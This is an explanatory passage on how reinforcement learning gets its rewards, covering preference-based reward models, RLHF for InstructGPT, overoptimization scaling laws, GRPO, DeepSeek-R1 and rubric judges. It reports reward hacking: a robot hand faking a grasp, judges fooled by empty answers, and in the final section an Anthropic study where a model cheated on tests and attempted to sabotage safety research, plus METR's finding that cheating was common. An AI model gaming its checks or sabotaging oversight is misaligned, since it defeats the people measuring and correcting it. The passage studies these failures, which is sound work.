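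The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where uncertainty is high. But CoastRunners always gave the same points for the same targets, leaving no uncertainty about the reward, so well-trained critics would probably have agreed that the lagoon was valuable. A person watching the boat could have seen at once that it was not racing, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it from circling.

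## Rewards from human judgement and automatic checks

Someone who can't write a reward for a task may still be able to demonstrate the task or recognise when it has been done well. A program can turn these demonstrations or judgements into a reward. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a program can also check the result directly. In each case the learning algorithm receives numerical rewards, so PPO and similar algorithms need few changes.

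### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. In the simplest version, the program assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. A reward $R$ then explains the demonstrated action $a^E(s)$ if no other action has a higher value under that reward:

$$Q^*_R(s,a^E(s)) \ge Q^*_R(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

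Unfortunately, many rewards pass this test. Suppose a person giving demonstrations in the five-cell corridor always steps right. All four rewards below explain the demonstrations, but they lead to different behavior if someone later locks the door to cell 5.

| Reward | Is "always right" a best policy? | Best behaviour once cell 5 is locked |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for cell 5 | yes | anything |
| −1 for cell 1 | yes | stay out of cell 1 |
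| +1 for cell 5, +0.5 for cell 1 | yes | go to cell 1 |
| 0 everywhere | yes, like every other policy | anything |

The demonstrations show that the person likes cell 5 at least as much as cell 1, but not whether cell 1 is good or bad. More demonstrations in the same corridor would not settle this, but demonstrations with the door locked might.

A common remedy is to assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes and follows each trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{\text{return}}$. A reward of 0 everywhere would then lead to random steps, so seeing a person reliably walk right is evidence against it. However, the inferred reward then depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their errors, even if we favour simple explanations.

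Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot with many joints and a non-human body, which a person could hardly control well enough to demonstrate anything. That person could still watch two attempts and say which was better.

### Comparisons

Christiano and colleagues built their method on such comparisons. Three processes run at the same time:

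1. A policy acts in the environment, and a standard algorithm trains it on predicted rewards.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the pair equal or impossible to compare.
3. A neural network $\hat r$, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that agree with the person's choices.

The third process needs a link between rewards and choices. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the predicted rewards of two clips, each added up over the whole clip, the model assumes that

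$$\hat P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}$$

If the totals are 3 and 2, the predicted probability of choosing the first clip is 73%. Training lowers a loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, training moves the totals closer together or reverses their order. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

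Adding 5 to the reward of every step would leave these probabilities unchanged, because both clips have the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of 0 and a fixed spread. They also changed the tasks so that they no longer ended early, for instance when a robot falls, because the agent could learn something about the goal from such an ending even without seeing the true reward.

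In one test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour. Nobody had to work out which joint angles and velocities make a backflip. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the test shows less about what an untrained person could do. On eight standard robot tasks, where contractors gave most of the feedback, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

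The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the game's own reward is hard to find, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking and so shaped the reward without being asked to.

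The team used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots, with settings that already worked on ordinary tasks. It adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, since a reward that keeps changing calls for more exploration. This is good evidence that the source of the reward can change while the algorithm stays nearly the same.

The timing of the feedback mattered more. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained to evaluate. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

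A reward model trained on human comparisons is also limited by what people can see. In an often-cited example from Christiano's team, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The reward model had correctly predicted people's choices, but those choices were wrong because people couldn't see that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

### Language models

OpenAI used the same idea to train InstructGPT, which follows instructions better than GPT-3, the language model it started from. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons and is much quicker than asking about each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons with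 the loss described above, then used PPO to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

PPO here faces a very short task. It receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a reward, and the episode ends. But the reward model has seen only a small part of all possible text, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

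If an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ scores 2 and has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, a $\beta$ of 0.1 lowers its reward by 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, to 1.7. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence from the starting model.

For a fixed reward model, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

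The best policy here has the same form as SAC's best policy for a given $Q$, except that the exponential is multiplied by the starting model's probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives a dull answer with reward 0 90% of the time and a good answer with reward 1 10% of the time. The good answer's probability rises to 45% with $\beta$ at 0.5, and to 99.96% with $\beta$ at 0.1. An answer that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

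People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stay within the given text. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language benchmarks, but mixing ordinary text prediction into the training largely corrected this.

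The reward represented the judgement of a small group of contractors. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted choices almost as well, with 72% accuracy for people whose data they had trained on and 70% for others. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers knew that this made the reward differ from their true objective.

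In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues on economic grounds that training a model towards one fixed weighting of goals helps if everybody shares that weighting, but makes the model less useful to people who want something else.

### Where more optimisation makes answers worse

A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, so raising its score should eventually stop improving the answers. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to measure their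 true quality.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores closely followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

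The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two curves and depend on the proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the penalty above. In both curves the first term is the initial gain and the second is the damage from exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for PPO. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ give:

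| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. The team proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

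One question from the experiment shows how the chosen answer changes as the proxy selects from more candidates. The language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the proxy chose a sponge. Out of 100, it chose a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. Out of 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Most people would probably disagree with that rating, which suggests that the gold model can also differ from human judgement.

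One cause of the gap is noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves with equal spread, then on average only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. But this noise can't make the true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers tend to be better in the training examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer improves the answer.

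Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks were later and higher. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference, and a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Pan and colleagues, in contrast, found that larger networks exploited flawed rewards more. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, so their result is only weak evidence that more capable learners don't exploit reward models more.

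The penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped training earlier on the curve, but it did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. The team warns that this result could depend on their settings. In practice, people adjust the penalty to suit the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that a weaker penalty helped with reward models of 70 billion parameters but not with smaller ones, and that training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes collapsed entirely.

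Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for PPO also describes these methods well.

How much does more human data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve, and the learner knows only the results of $M$ comparisons. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

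$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The logarithm arises because the best of a set of random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above. Comparisons help a learner find the best of the answers they cover, so each further improvement takes many times more comparisons. The formula also implies that the permitted distance $K$ should grow with $\log M$. A smaller distance wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks letting the learner exploit the reward model.

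Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, the square root of the logarithm grows by only 40%. Their formula explained 99% of the variation in peak quality for the smallest proxy, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. They used only methods that select or reweight finished answers, without reinforcement learning or human judges.

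### Rewards computed by a check

A maths problem with a known answer doesn't require a reward model. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it can run tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards.

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but removes the value network. That network is usually about as large as the language model itself, and it is hard to train because typically only the last token of an answer receives a reward (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025).

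GRPO instead writes a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. If answer $i$ receives reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the others less likely.

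| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to score |

When all four answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the check, so questions have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. The group average is also a crude baseline, because it treats every token in an answer alike. If a proof goes wrong in its last line, training also makes the correct lines before it less likely.

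Dividing by the standard deviation makes the algorithm insensitive to the scale of the reward, so a designer who gives 10 instead of 1 gets the same advantages. GRPO is simpler than PPO partly because it is less general, as it needs many attempts from exactly the same starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO. This is easy with text, because a program can submit the same prompt again, but a physical robot can't return to precisely the same position 16 times.

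### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* that September. An experimental version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained language model that had not been trained on worked examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), R1-Zero's rewards came entirely from rules. One rule checked whether the answer was right, and another checked whether the reasoning was in the required format.

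R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to AI Paper Delta's summary of the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports DeepSeek's claim that the model learned strategies such as checking its own work, without examples chosen by people. The model was rewarded for correct answers, not for checking, but checked answers were presumably correct more often.

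R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. To build R1, the team first trained a model on thousands of readable examples, then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. Nature Asia reports that it still mixed languages occasionally and had not improved much at software engineering.

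DeepSeek's researchers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that such models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken more computing power. They used reward models only in the last stage, to make R1 more helpful and less harmful in general conversation, where no rule can check the answer.

### What the pretrained model contributes

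R1-Zero's gains may not show that one simple algorithm can learn to reason from a reward of 1 or 0, because some models improve even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a mathematical language model from the Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard maths benchmark rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama, gained little or nothing from the random rewards.

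A random reward is independent of the answer, so it acts like a baseline in the policy gradient and has zero effect on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping that GRPO takes from PPO, which on average favours whatever the model is already likely to write. For the Qwen model, this included reasoning in program code, which correlated with correct answers. Qwen's training data may also have contained some of the benchmark's problems, in which case almost any further training could bring out answers it had already seen.

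This shows that a rising score on one model is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. A researcher also needs to test random rewards, and to run the tests on more than one family of models. The result doesn't show that R1-Zero's reward was useless, because R1-Zero was a different and much larger model, and nobody has reported a similar gain for it from random rewards.

The mathematics of GRPO suggests why the pretrained model matters so much. If the model solves a problem once in ten attempts, a group of 16 answers has an 81% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, like the agent guessing the 20-move lock, only about one group in 60,000 contains a correct answer. Pretraining on human text makes an otherwise impractical search manageable because sensible answers are likely from the start.

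For language models, most of the generality probably comes from the pretrained model. The algorithm is general in that the same update works on maths, code and conversation, but it contains no knowledge of how to do any of them. A small network with random initial weights would almost never produce a correct proof for the algorithm to reinforce.

### Checks that miss part of the task

An automatic check can be accurate and still test the wrong thing. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write specifications, which are formal statements of what a program does. A tool called a verifier can prove that a program satisfies its specification. The specification "true" holds for every program, so it always passes but gives no information about what the program does. If the reward is 1 for passing the verifier, this specification earns as much as a useful one.

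To solve this, they added tests that a good specification should reject. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, one test pairs the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the wrong result 100. A weak specification requires only that, if the list isn't empty, the result be at least as large as every number in it. It accepts 100, rejects only one of four such tests, and scores 0.25. A stronger specification also requires the result to be in the list, and scores 0.75 because it still doesn't cover empty lists. Huang and colleagues report that, on a benchmark unlike the training data, a model trained this way passed the verifier 50% more often than one trained only on examples, and its specifications were 26% more complete.

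The finer reward still depends on which wrong results a language model selected. It also treats the existing program as correct, so if the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug earns the highest reward.

There may be no equivalent of a verifier for medical advice or an essay. One approach is to use a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model checks one by one. Suppose an answer about chest pain earns 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets only the last two criteria gets half the reward but omits the advice that might save the patient. The designer can give the first criterion more weight or make it compulsory, but only if someone recognizes the problem.

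Rubrics can still help, because they break a vague judgement into smaller ones that a model is more likely to get right. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions and got better results with rubrics than with a judge that gave each answer a single overall rating.

The judge is still a neural network, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that several language models used as judges would often mark an answer correct when it contained only an opening phrase and no solution. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to write only such phrases. Retraining the judge on examples of this trick fixed much of the problem, but that required someone to discover the trick first.

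### Reward hacking by current language models

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable enough to actively manipulate a reward. Models that write and run code now have many opportunities to do so, because the tests that determine their reward are often in the same computer system they work in.

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that were known to be vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to those tasks, including attempting to sabotage AI safety research. Ordinary training from human feedback improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the bad behaviour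 remained when it worked on longer tasks.

The boat in CoastRunners learned only to circle in a lagoon. A language model is trained on many descriptions of people who cheat and what else they do, so rewarding one kind of cheating may strengthen a whole pattern of behaviour. One of Anthropic's remedies fits this explanation. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still exploited them, but its bad behaviour elsewhere mostly disappeared. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study shows what reward hacking can lead to, not how often it happens.

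Exploits also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust, but the large difference suggests that cheating was common on the longest tasks. METR could calculate both figures only because it had identified which successful attempts involved cheating. A training run that used the same tests as its reward, without identifying the cheating, would have reinforced successes with and without cheating equally.
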